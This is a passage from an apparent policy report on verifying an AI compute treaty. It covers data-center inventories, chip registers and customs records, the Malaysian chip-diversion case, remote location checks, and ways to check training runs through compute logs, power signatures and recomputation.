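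The scheme gives operators little reason to improve their reporting. The Green Web Foundation wrote in *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for failing to report. The Commission now plans to give a public sustainability label to each data center that reports, starting in August 2027, which may appeal to operators with good figures. According to Philip Lee, an Irish law firm, the March 2026 draft of the labeling rules exempts data centers that exclusively serve defense and civil protection. If a treaty register copied that exemption, it would omit the data centers that other governments would be most suspicious of.

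Governments would learn little about AI even from complete answers. The EU's form measures server capacity with an index that may not capture servers built around GPUs, as the consultants concede. Reporting is also slow because each report covers the previous calendar year, so a data center that opened in January 2026 would normally first appear in May 2027. An AI register would need operators to file a declaration before they switch on a site, and another whenever they add or replace a large number of chips.

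### The American survey

The United States is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistics agency, began three pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one data center. Participation was voluntary, and a company with 20 sites could report on only one.

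In April, the agency's head, Tristan Abbey, told two senators that it planned to develop a mandatory survey (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Capitol Releases reports that the pilots were due to end by September 30 and that the mandatory survey would follow. Before starting the mandatory survey, the agency must publish its proposal and take public comments under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a law that limits how federal agencies collect information. The 120 days allowed by the 2025 draft treaty would leave no time for a pilot.

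### Comparing declarations with other records

Other public bodies and companies already hold much of the information needed for an inventory. The difficulty for the ministry is that these records are spread across different offices, often at different levels of government, and filed under different company names.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
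| Grid connection | Grid operator or local distribution company | Address, customer, contracted power | Sites that make their own power; machines inside a factory or campus that already had a connection |
| Building permit | Municipal planning office | Address, floor area, applicant | Converted buildings; the operator, if a landowner applied; later changes of plan |
| Generator permit | Environmental agency | Number and size of generators and gas turbines | Sites with little backup power; countries that require no permit |
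| Tax incentive | Finance ministry, investment agency or local council | Owner, promised investment, timetable | Companies that never applied |
| Satellite image | Commercial image sellers; sometimes a national mapping agency | Construction dates, cooling units, generators, substations | Sites with no visible cooling; chip types; customers |

Grid records are the best place to begin. A 100 MW data center uses as much electricity as a small city, so the network company will have studied its connection long before construction ends. But a developer in a hurry may not wait for a grid connection. Jacobs describes in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* how xAI first powered its Colossus 2 site near Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. An official looking only at Tennessee's generator permits would have missed the turbines. Fuel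 contracts and pipeline connections could reveal such a site, so the energy regulator should also ask gas suppliers about large new customers.

Tax records are useful because data centers are so expensive that few companies building one would pass up a tax break, and the application usually names the owner. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, or about $3 billion for a 100 MW site. However, a developer trying to hide would not apply for a tax break.

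An official who finds an undeclared site in these records should write to the owner and then visit. The explanation will often be ordinary, such as a canceled project or a refrigerated warehouse.

### What outsiders can find without legal powers

Epoch AI has produced the most useful demonstration of how much can be learned about data centers from public records. Its researchers find possible sites in news stories, company announcements, social media posts and older databases. They then look for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Permits and company documents help them identify the owner, planned size and timetable.

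To estimate a site's power, analysts count its cooling units and their fans and measure the fans' diameter. They then use a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, to estimate cooling capacity from these measurements. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed almost exactly the same capacity.

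The same cooling equipment can remove up to twice as much heat as the model predicts, or as little as half, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice, and expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the researchers tuned the model partly on the cases they used to test it, so it may be somewhat less accurate on other data centers. The analyst also has to identify the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for the building.

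Some data centers have few external features to count. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its search may miss many sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of compute. The 14 MW cluster in the training example is well below that threshold.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that the 13 American sites in its database as of November 2025 held about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, or roughly 15 percent. About 85 percent of the world's AI compute therefore lay outside the database. Jacobs reversed the figure, reporting that the sites hidden from Epoch AI held roughly 15 percent.

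Coverage has since improved. Epoch AI estimated it at 45 percent on November 6, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The database now includes sites in countries that publish far less than the United States does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

A national government should be better than Epoch AI at finding data centers on its own territory. It can order the grid company to list its largest customers and send inspectors into the buildings, while Epoch AI has to search for press releases. Satellite images are most useful to a government for checking what operators and local officials report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using them this way, but it draws on Epoch AI's project,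 so it is not a separate test of the method. A ministry without image analysts could leave this analysis to a treaty secretariat.

### From megawatts to chips

Suppose the grid company reports a 100 MW connection, and the operator has not yet declared what is inside. Part of the power goes to cooling and electrical losses. Engineers express this as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power divided by the power that reaches the IT equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others. At 1.25, the machines get:

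100 MW ÷ 1.25 = 80 MW

The next step is to divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other IT equipment, which brings the figure to 1.45. Servers seldom draw their full rated power, so 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable estimate. Each processor in the GB200 system can draw 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI's factors imply about 1.83 kilowatts with the rest of the server included, or 2.09 with the additional 14 percent.

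| Chips installed | Power per chip | Number in 80 MW | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 kW | 57,000 | 57,000 |
| GB200, server only | 1.83 kW | 44,000 | 110,000 |
| GB200, with other IT equipment | 2.09 kW | 38,000 | 96,000 |

The last column uses Nvidia's published speeds, by which one of the newer processors equals about 2.5 H100s. So a hall of GB200s has nearly twice the compute of a hall of H100s, despite holding fewer chips. If half of the machines do ordinary work such as web hosting, every number in the last two columns falls by half. Without knowing the chip type or the share of AI work, an official could say only that the building holds between 28,000 and 110,000 H100-equivalents. If the 80 MW figure were estimated from a satellite image rather than read from a meter, the range would be even wider.

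That range is too wide for a treaty declaration, but it is narrow enough to reveal a very inaccurate one. An operator that declared 5,000 H100s at this site would account for only 7 of its 80 MW and would have to explain the rest.

Such an estimate can quickly go out of date. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the data center had 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026. Epoch AI expects it to have 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Power would grow by two-thirds while compute would grow to about four and a half times its earlier level, because each new generation of chips does more work per watt. An operator can also replace old chips without any change visible by satellite.

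### Estimating how many sites are missing

After comparing its records, a government can estimate how many data centers it has still missed by checking how many of those on one list also appear on a second. Biologists count fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Say that grid and permit records yield 80 data centers and operators declare 60, with 48 sites on both lists. The grid and permit list contains 48 of the 60 declared sites, or 80 percent. If it also contains 80 percent of all the sites in the country, the total is:

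80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different sites, so about 8 are on neither.

This works only if being on one list makes a site no more likely to be on the other. Data centers rarely behave that way, since a large new site is easy to find in permit records and also has a legal department that files declarations, while a small one in a converted warehouse may do neither. The same three totals could come from a country with 64 large sites and 80 small ones:

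| | True number | Grid and permit list | Declared | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 64 | 60 | 48 | 45 |
| Small | 80 | 20 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 144 | 80 | 60 | 48 |

Here the simple calculation still gives 100, but the true total is 144, so 52 sites are missing rather than 8. All but one of the missing sites are small. The ministry could find the error by estimating each size group separately, which gives 64 large sites (60 × 48 ÷ 45) and 80 small ones (20 × 12 ÷ 3). But only three small sites are on both lists, and one more or one fewer would change the estimate for small sites to 60 or 120.

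Clerical mistakes can instead make the estimate too high. If the grid company lists a site under the landowner's name and the declaration uses the operator's, officials may count one data center as two. Missing four matches out of 48 would raise the simple estimate from 100 to 109. Matching sites by address or map coordinates avoids most of these errors.

Calculations based on the two lists cannot correct for a site that has no chance of appearing on either. For example, a military data center with its own power plant and exemptions from permits and declarations would leave all the totals unchanged. A third list helps only if its source can reveal sites that the first two miss. Satellite images might show the power plant, and chip import records might show a delivery that no declared site can account for.

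## Counting and tracking AI chips

Import records can reveal an undeclared site only if they identify the shipments that contained AI chips, and most do not. Chips are also easy to move. A thousand H100s take up 125 servers, which weigh about 130 kilograms each and would fit in one large truck. So even a government that has found every data center needs a separate way to track the chips.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

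A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a contractor such as TSMC makes it. After testing, the chip goes onto a module with a serial number. A server builder puts several modules into one machine (eight in the standard H100 server) and sells it directly or through a distributor. The buyer may install the machine in someone else's building. Each company keeps records for its own purposes, mainly billing and warranty claims.

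| Step | Record | Who holds it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Test results and a serial number for each module | Chip designer and its contractors | The eventual user |
| Server assembly | A build list matching chip serial numbers to a server | Server builder | Where a reseller sends the server |
| Export | Invoice, packing list, export declaration, any license | Exporter and its government | Whether the goods arrived and stayed |
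| Import | Declaration of importer, tariff code, value and weight | Host state's customs service | Usually the chip model and serial numbers |
| Installation | List of machines and their rack positions | Owner of the machines | Anything the owner omits; the landlord may have no copy |
| Repair or resale | Warranty claim or invoice | Maker, seller and buyer | Private sales that nobody reports |
| Scrap | Recycler's certificate | Owner and recycler | Serial numbers, if the certificate gives only a weight |

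The build list is the most useful of these records because it links each chip to a machine that an inspector can find. A government could ask for it long after the sale, although the builder is usually abroad and may refuse. Later records are less reliable. For example, when a chip fails, the maker may send a replacement with a different serial number, leaving the owner's list wrong until someone corrects it.

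### Why customs records do not identify chips

Almost every customs service classifies goods with the six-digit codes of the Harmonized System. The codes distinguish computers from computer parts and integrated circuits, but they don't show how fast a chip calculates. A server with eight H100s can enter a country under the same code as an office file server. Countries may add digits of their own, so a government could create a separate code for AI servers, but an importer could still declare the wrong code.

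Shipping papers have similar gaps. An invoice may name the model, but a bill of lading often lists only "servers" or "computer parts", with the number of boxes and their weight. Customs officers can instead inspect shipments with an unusually high declared value per kilogram. An eight-chip H100 server costs many times as much as an ordinary server, so this check can flag it, but only if the importer declares the true value.

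American export papers have a more helpful label, the classification number that the US government gives controlled goods, such as 3A090 for many AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them (Mondaq, 2026). A host government could require importers to copy that number onto the customs declaration. This would flag most controlled shipments at almost no cost, but one number covers several chip or computer models, and chips made without American technology may not have one.

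### What a register of serial numbers would add

A chip register would list each chip's model, serial number, server, owner and site. The owner would file an entry when the chip arrived and another whenever they moved, sold, replaced, exported or scrapped it. A register of 50,000 chips would still be a small database.

A register lets officials compare reports from different companies. If a supplier reports shipping 800 chips and the buyer registers 760, officials know which 40 to ask about. If they had only the buyer's count, they would find 760 chips at the site and see no sign of a problem. If the same serial number appears at two sites, someone has made a mistake, moved the chip without reporting it or forged a label.

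An importer that wants to hide chips will not register them, so the government should also get the serial numbers from the supplier. Customs could hold each shipment until the importer's registrations match the supplier's list.

### What Malaysia did not know

Malaysia had 117 approved data center projects in November 2026, of which 55 were operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Lowyat.NET's *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026) cites a Digital Ministry figure of 27 projects approved by a government task force as of July, with one operating. The count varies by office, presumably because the two figures cover different kinds of approval.

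Malaysia already had controls on chips leaving its territory. Since July 14, 2025, anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moving them through the country, has needed a permit, though importing them requires none. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) gives the year as 2026, but The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reported the announcement on the day it was made.

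The controls came under scrutiny because of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, which installs its own servers in rented space in Malaysian data centers. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of Nvidia technology that the United States bars from export to China. The New York Times found the shipments in trade records, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (2026). The shipments would be legal if the chips stayed in Malaysia for a permitted use. But The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that Singapore's authorities suspect servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere.

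Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the allegations remain unproven. The company said in December 2025 that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites and found no evidence of illicit transfers. It has since announced an audit of its inventory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The Malaysian ministry says any visits were routine monitoring and that it never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

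Malaysian ministers gave conflicting accounts of the government's inquiry. On November 10, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix, and on November 12 he said it had no plans to. On November 13 his ministry announced that it was working with customs to find out whether the company's chips had left the country. The next day the home minister said police had been investigating the possible diversion of Nvidia chips through Malaysia since April 2025. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that Johari's ministry leads that inquiry, which also involves customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator. The police inquiry may be broader than the one Johari was asked about, but the public statements give no sign that the agencies were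 working from the same information.

On November 12, Johari announced the planned disclosure of chip imports and power use and said it would become law. He later narrowed the plan to GPUs subject to US export controls. The Digital Ministry expects to present its data center bill to Parliament in 2027. Meanwhile, Johari has asked the US government for a list of companies importing Nvidia's chips so Malaysia can create a registry. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament on December 1, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

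The narrower plan would help Malaysia satisfy Washington, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty declaration. Chinese-made chips could fall outside it, and the list of covered chips would change whenever US policy did. Johari did not say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. Without serial numbers, officials could not use the register to check whether the chips in a data hall were the ones the company had imported.

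Malaysia's most obvious problem was its law. Nobody had to report chips coming in, and the permit for chips going out took effect on July 14, 2025, after the shipments in the New York Times' records. Anyone who re-exported those chips before then would not have needed a permit, although lying to customs was already an offense. The permit also relies on a "catch-all" power over unlisted goods that someone knows or reasonably believes may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. An exporter could argue that ordinary AI training has nothing to do with such weapons. Putting the chips on Malaysia's list of strategic items would weaken that argument, and the government was reviewing the idea when it announced the permit, according to SpaceDaily's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of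 US-made AI chips* (2025).

The government lacked data partly because it had not used existing records. Import declarations name the importer, and journalists found Speedmatrix in trade records, so the customs service probably could have answered part of Johari's question. Johari said on November 18 that he had yet to see documents showing that tenants had traded the chips, and that investigators would need the shipping manifests, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. The government knew even less about who was using the chips. An analyst at MBSB Research told The Straits Times that operators had never had to disclose their customers and that most had promised them confidentiality.

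There is much less evidence that Malaysia has a staff shortage. The ministry had people to visit data centers, and six agencies had people to assign to the investigation. In November and December, ministers complained about a lack of information, not a lack of inspectors. But people can visit a site without being able to tell one AI chip from another, and Malaysia may find that it lacks people with that skill once it has a register to check.

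Officials could start checking Speedmatrix without waiting for the new law. They could ask Megaspeed's suppliers for the serial numbers of the chips in the 200 shipments, then look for those chips in the data halls where Speedmatrix is a tenant.

### Checking the total

Once a government has totals for imports, exports and scrap, it can calculate how many chips should be in the country:

expected stock = opening stock + imports + domestic production − exports − scrap

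Suppose a country starts with no AI chips and makes none. It imports 50,000, exports 2,000 and scraps 500:

50,000 − 2,000 − 500 = 47,500

Inspectors then count 46,000 chips, with a margin of error of 800, which leaves a gap of 1,500. The number of missing chips is probably between 700 and 2,300. If the import total could also be wrong by 500, and the two errors are independent, the combined margin is √(800² + 500²), or about 940, which is still well below the gap. If the 1,500 missing chips were H100s, they could complete the 10^25 FLOP training run in about 200 days.

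Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for uranium and plutonium, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". A gap does not prove smuggling, because the missing chips could be in transit, in a repair shop or in a store of spare parts. The operator may also have counted GB200 modules while customs counted processors.

A country that starts keeping records late has to count its existing chips first. Malaysia could not get a meaningful balance from its 2027 imports alone, because many of its chips arrived earlier. A balance can also match by coincidence. If smugglers bring in 1,500 unrecorded chips and take out 1,500 recorded ones, the total will still match, and inspectors will be able to detect the exchange only by checking serial numbers.

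### Checking a sample

Inspectors rarely have time to examine every chip, but they can check a random sample. To look for missing chips, they pick serial numbers from the register and ask the operator to show them those chips. In a thorough inspection, they also pick chips in the hall and look them up in the register, which can reveal undeclared chips but not missing ones.

Let N be the number of chips on the register, D the number missing and n the number checked. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this at 5 percent gives the sample needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one:

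n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/D))

If 100 of the 10,000 chips on a register are missing, inspectors need to check about 295 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 10 are missing, they need to check about 2,600. At five minutes a chip, one inspector would take about 25 hours to check the first sample and about 217 to check the second.

A government therefore has to decide how small a loss it needs to detect. If a treaty covered clusters of 16 chips, finding 16 missing chips among 10,000 would take about 1,700 checks. A much smaller sample would reveal the loss of enough chips for a major training run.

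### How operators can defeat a count

An operator that has sold its H100s could fill the racks with older or broken chips and attach false labels. An inspector who only counts boxes or reads stickers would miss the substitution. A better check is to switch on the server, read the serial number electronically and have the chip run a calculation that takes an H100 a known amount of time. An older chip will take longer. The strongest evidence is a cryptographic signature, which the chip produces with a secret key stored inside it. The inspector sends a random number for the chip to sign, so the operator cannot prepare the signature in advance.

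An operator with several sites could also show inspectors the same chips twice. If inspectors visited one site on Monday and another on Thursday, and the operator trucked 1,000 chips from the first to the second in between, a simple count would include them at both. Comparing serial numbers would expose this unless the operator had forged them. Inspectors could also visit both sites on the same day or put seals on the racks. Scher and Thiergart suggest using security cameras to show that declared chips do not leave, and think physical inspection could be used immediately if inspectors can get in.

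Surprise helps against both methods. An operator can borrow chips to fill its empty racks if it has a month's notice, but probably not if it has only a few hours.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip that can sign messages can also help prove where it is. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore receives the reply 2 milliseconds after sending the number, the signal has covered at most 400 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometers. A chip in Johor could reply that quickly, but one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

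An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer because the signal cannot travel faster. The main weakness is the secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. An ordinary computer in Johor could then reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. They think the method will probably need chips with better protection against tampering. Slow networks also make the result less precise, since a reply after 10 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 1,000 kilometers.

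Nvidia already has software that does some of this. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool monitors more than 100,000 chips (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026), only around 1 percent of the world's stock. It estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

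TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that a program on each server sends the data to a service run by Nvidia. The cryptographic check works on Nvidia's two newest chip generations but not on the H100's generation. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how it will verify locations during audits. The tool is meant to help customers prove their compliance to US officials, so a host government would have to negotiate its own access, perhaps as a condition of the data center's permit.

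The US Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the annual defense bill with minimal changes. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not at the time of her report.

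Under the Act's June 2026 text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the Commerce Department could accept periodic audits or, for some American-controlled operators, statements that all chips are accounted for, instead of requiring location signals. The department would have a year from enactment to impose the requirement, which would apply when companies export chips or transfer them abroad. The text does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips, so the first version may lack the stronger protection that Scher and Thiergart consider necessary.

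The chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more plausible.

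The Chip Security Act would cost the US government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate covers writing rules, processing licenses, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, but not a global inspection program.

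For other governments, the most valuable part of the Act could be a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The June text allows the Commerce Department to keep this record but does not require it to. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so companies could prepare for them. Both criticisms apply to the June text. Even if the department kept the record, Malaysia could use it only if the US government agreed to share it or the data went into an international register.

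## Checking training runs and the developers behind them

Even a complete chip register would not show what the chips compute. The same 10,000 H100s can be used to train a model in March, answer users' questions in April and forecast the weather in May without being moved. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to distinguish training a model from serving it to users at the level of the chip, because both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

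One proposed method is compute accounting, in which the operator explains how it used enough of its chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) to rule out a forbidden training run.

### Two estimates of the same run

An official can estimate the size of a run from the hardware or from the model. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 H100s for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent of their peak speed:

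10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The other estimate uses the number of parameters and the amount of training text, which engineers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 12.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.28 × 10^13 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

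The estimates agree, and the run is about three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would have crossed the threshold on day 29. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. For those, the rule counts only the parameters in use.)

An official with only the hardware figure knows that the cluster had 21.6 million chip-hours available. The chips could have done one large run, ten runs that each stayed under the threshold, or no training at all. Their efficiency is also uncertain. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports reaching only about 5 percent of peak speed with a small model designed to be easy to audit. At that rate, the same chip-hours would yield 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

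An official with only the model figure has to trust the developer about the number of training tokens. The official could count the parameters in the finished model but could not determine from it how many tokens were used to train it. If the developer claimed 4 trillion tokens instead of 12.8 trillion, the declared run would come to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

With both figures, the official could see that something was wrong. At 40 percent of peak speed, the declared run would need only 6.7 million chip-hours. The developer would have to explain the other 14.9 million, enough for another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If it replied that the chips ran at only 12 percent of their peak, the official could ask for the training log, which normally records how many tokens the cluster processed each second.

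Some of the gap can be legitimate, because developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer reports a run of 10^25 FLOP, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest developer could exaggerate this overhead to hide other work, so the authority needs someone who knows how much is normal.

### What each check requires

| Check | Access | Equipment | Skill | Usable now? |
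|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of a run | A law that makes developers report planned runs | A secure way to receive documents | Basic knowledge of AI training | Yes |
| Chip-hours from logs | The operator's job records and power readings | Ordinary computers; the authority's own power meter | Data center engineering | Yes |
| Comparison with the developer's account | Model size, token count and training log | Ordinary computers | Machine-learning engineering | Yes, but a developer can falsify its account |
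| Power signatures | The chips' power cables, and the code while inspectors record permitted work | Current sensors and recorders | Signal analysis | No, research on single chips |
| Recomputation | Saved copies of the model, the code and the data | Hundreds of AI chips for a large model | A team of machine-learning engineers | Only for small models prepared in advance |
| Limits on connections between chips | The network equipment and the server hall | Slower network links and cameras | Network engineering | Probably, with existing technology |
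| Interviews | The right to question staff | None | Investigation, with an engineer's help | Yes |

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more pessimistic about current methods. They conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about data center computations, but could after about five years of serious effort. But they assume that the states distrust each other and use the same data centers for military secrets. A government auditing a company under its own law can demand code and records that a rival state would never hand over, so it can do more with current methods. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that access can substitute for mature technology.

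### Notices and logs

Advance notice of a training run gives the authority a set of claims to check later. The notice should state the site, the number of chips, the dates, and the planned parameters and tokens. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which would go further and require an authority's approval before training. EU law requires only a notice. A provider must report a model within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the 10^25 threshold, and the European Commission receives these reports through a secure platform called EU SEND.

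A developer planning a forbidden run would not send a notice, so the authority also needs the data center's records. A program called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips and logs each job's start and end times, user account and number of chips. One job that occupies 10,000 chips for 90 days is easy to notice, because serving a model efficiently takes only dozens or a few hundred linked chips at a time. A developer could divide the run into many jobs under different names, but the jobs would still have to exchange data.

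The operator can edit the scheduler's log, so officials should compare the log with the electricity meter. At 14 megawatts, the 10,000 H100s would use about 30 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. If the log showed half of the chips idle while the meter showed nearly full power, the log would be wrong. But serving users also takes a lot of power, so the total would not show whether the chips were training a model.

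### Recognizing training from its power use

The pattern of chips' power use over time may show whether they are training a model, which their total power use does not. During training, chips repeatedly process a batch of data and then update the model, and each update changes the current they draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power use of one Nvidia H200 chip 10 million times a second in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Their software distinguished training from serving and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to it.

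They then disguised training as serving in four ways. Software prepared for other disguises, but not the one being tested, caught at least 99 percent of the training in three cases and between 48 and 88 percent in the fourth. Adding a second test that looked for individual updates raised the rate in the fourth case to at least 98 percent.

Scher and Thiergart had proposed a different approach, in which inspectors would read an operator's code while recording the power use of its permitted work, then later investigate any departure from that recording. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 GPU with a current sensor around its power cable. Although the detector was trained only on permitted work, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples of hidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of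 training hidden among ordinary serving, usually within about three seconds.

The recording is the weak point. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted work out of the recording, the detector raised an almost constant alarm, so an inspector would notice the mistake. When the recording included some training, the detector classified training as normal and raised no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later run some known training to test the alarm. Even that may not be enough, because one detector built from a contaminated recording caught ordinary training but missed a disguised version.

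False alarms could also be a problem at a large site. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The authority could ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together, but nobody has shown that this works, because Kimpson tested a single chip with a model about 2,400 times smaller than the one in the example. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought the method could be ready in less than two years, which now looks optimistic.

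A cheaper version would need only one power meter for the whole site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether training can be detected from regular patterns in a data center's total power draw, but so far only with simulated data.

### Repeating part of a run

An auditor can also test whether a declared run took place by repeating small parts of it. During training, the developer saves regular snapshots of the model and records the data and settings used between them. The auditor picks two consecutive snapshots at random, repeats the training steps from the earlier one, and compares the result with the later one.

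Repeating the whole training run from a new random starting point would prove little because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs that start from different random values produce different, equally valid models. But repeating a short stretch of the run from a saved snapshot, with the same data, gives almost the same result each time.

Even an honest repetition may still give slightly different results, because computers round numbers as they add them and different chips add them in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that these small errors can accumulate. The auditor then has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a generous margin leaves room for cheating.

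Donaghy and colleagues removed the differences by forcing every calculation into a fixed order. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s in 29.5 days, and anyone can repeat any step on other hardware and get an identical result. Training took about five times as long as with standard software on the same cluster, so the 90-day run in the example above would take 450 days. Their company, Gensyn, owns the software that fixes the order, so an authority would have to examine that software before relying on it.

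*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system with less overhead. It takes a fingerprint of the model after each training step and repeats a random selection of steps. It slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19 percent. But the practical version assumes that developers cannot tamper with a protected program running on their own machines. That may be reasonable for checking academic papers, its intended use, but a company hiding a forbidden training run would have much more reason to attack the program.

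The equipment needed grows with the model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter run took 800,000 steps and the developer saved a snapshot every 100 steps, as Donaghy and colleagues did. That makes 8,000 intervals. If the developer had falsified 5 percent of them, an auditor who repeated 59 at random would have a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

Repeating 59 of the intervals between snapshots takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, but it would occupy 1,000 H100s for about a week, or 128 of them for 51 days. The snapshots, at roughly 5 terabytes each, would fill about 40 petabytes. Saving them less often would reduce the storage, but each interval would take longer to repeat.

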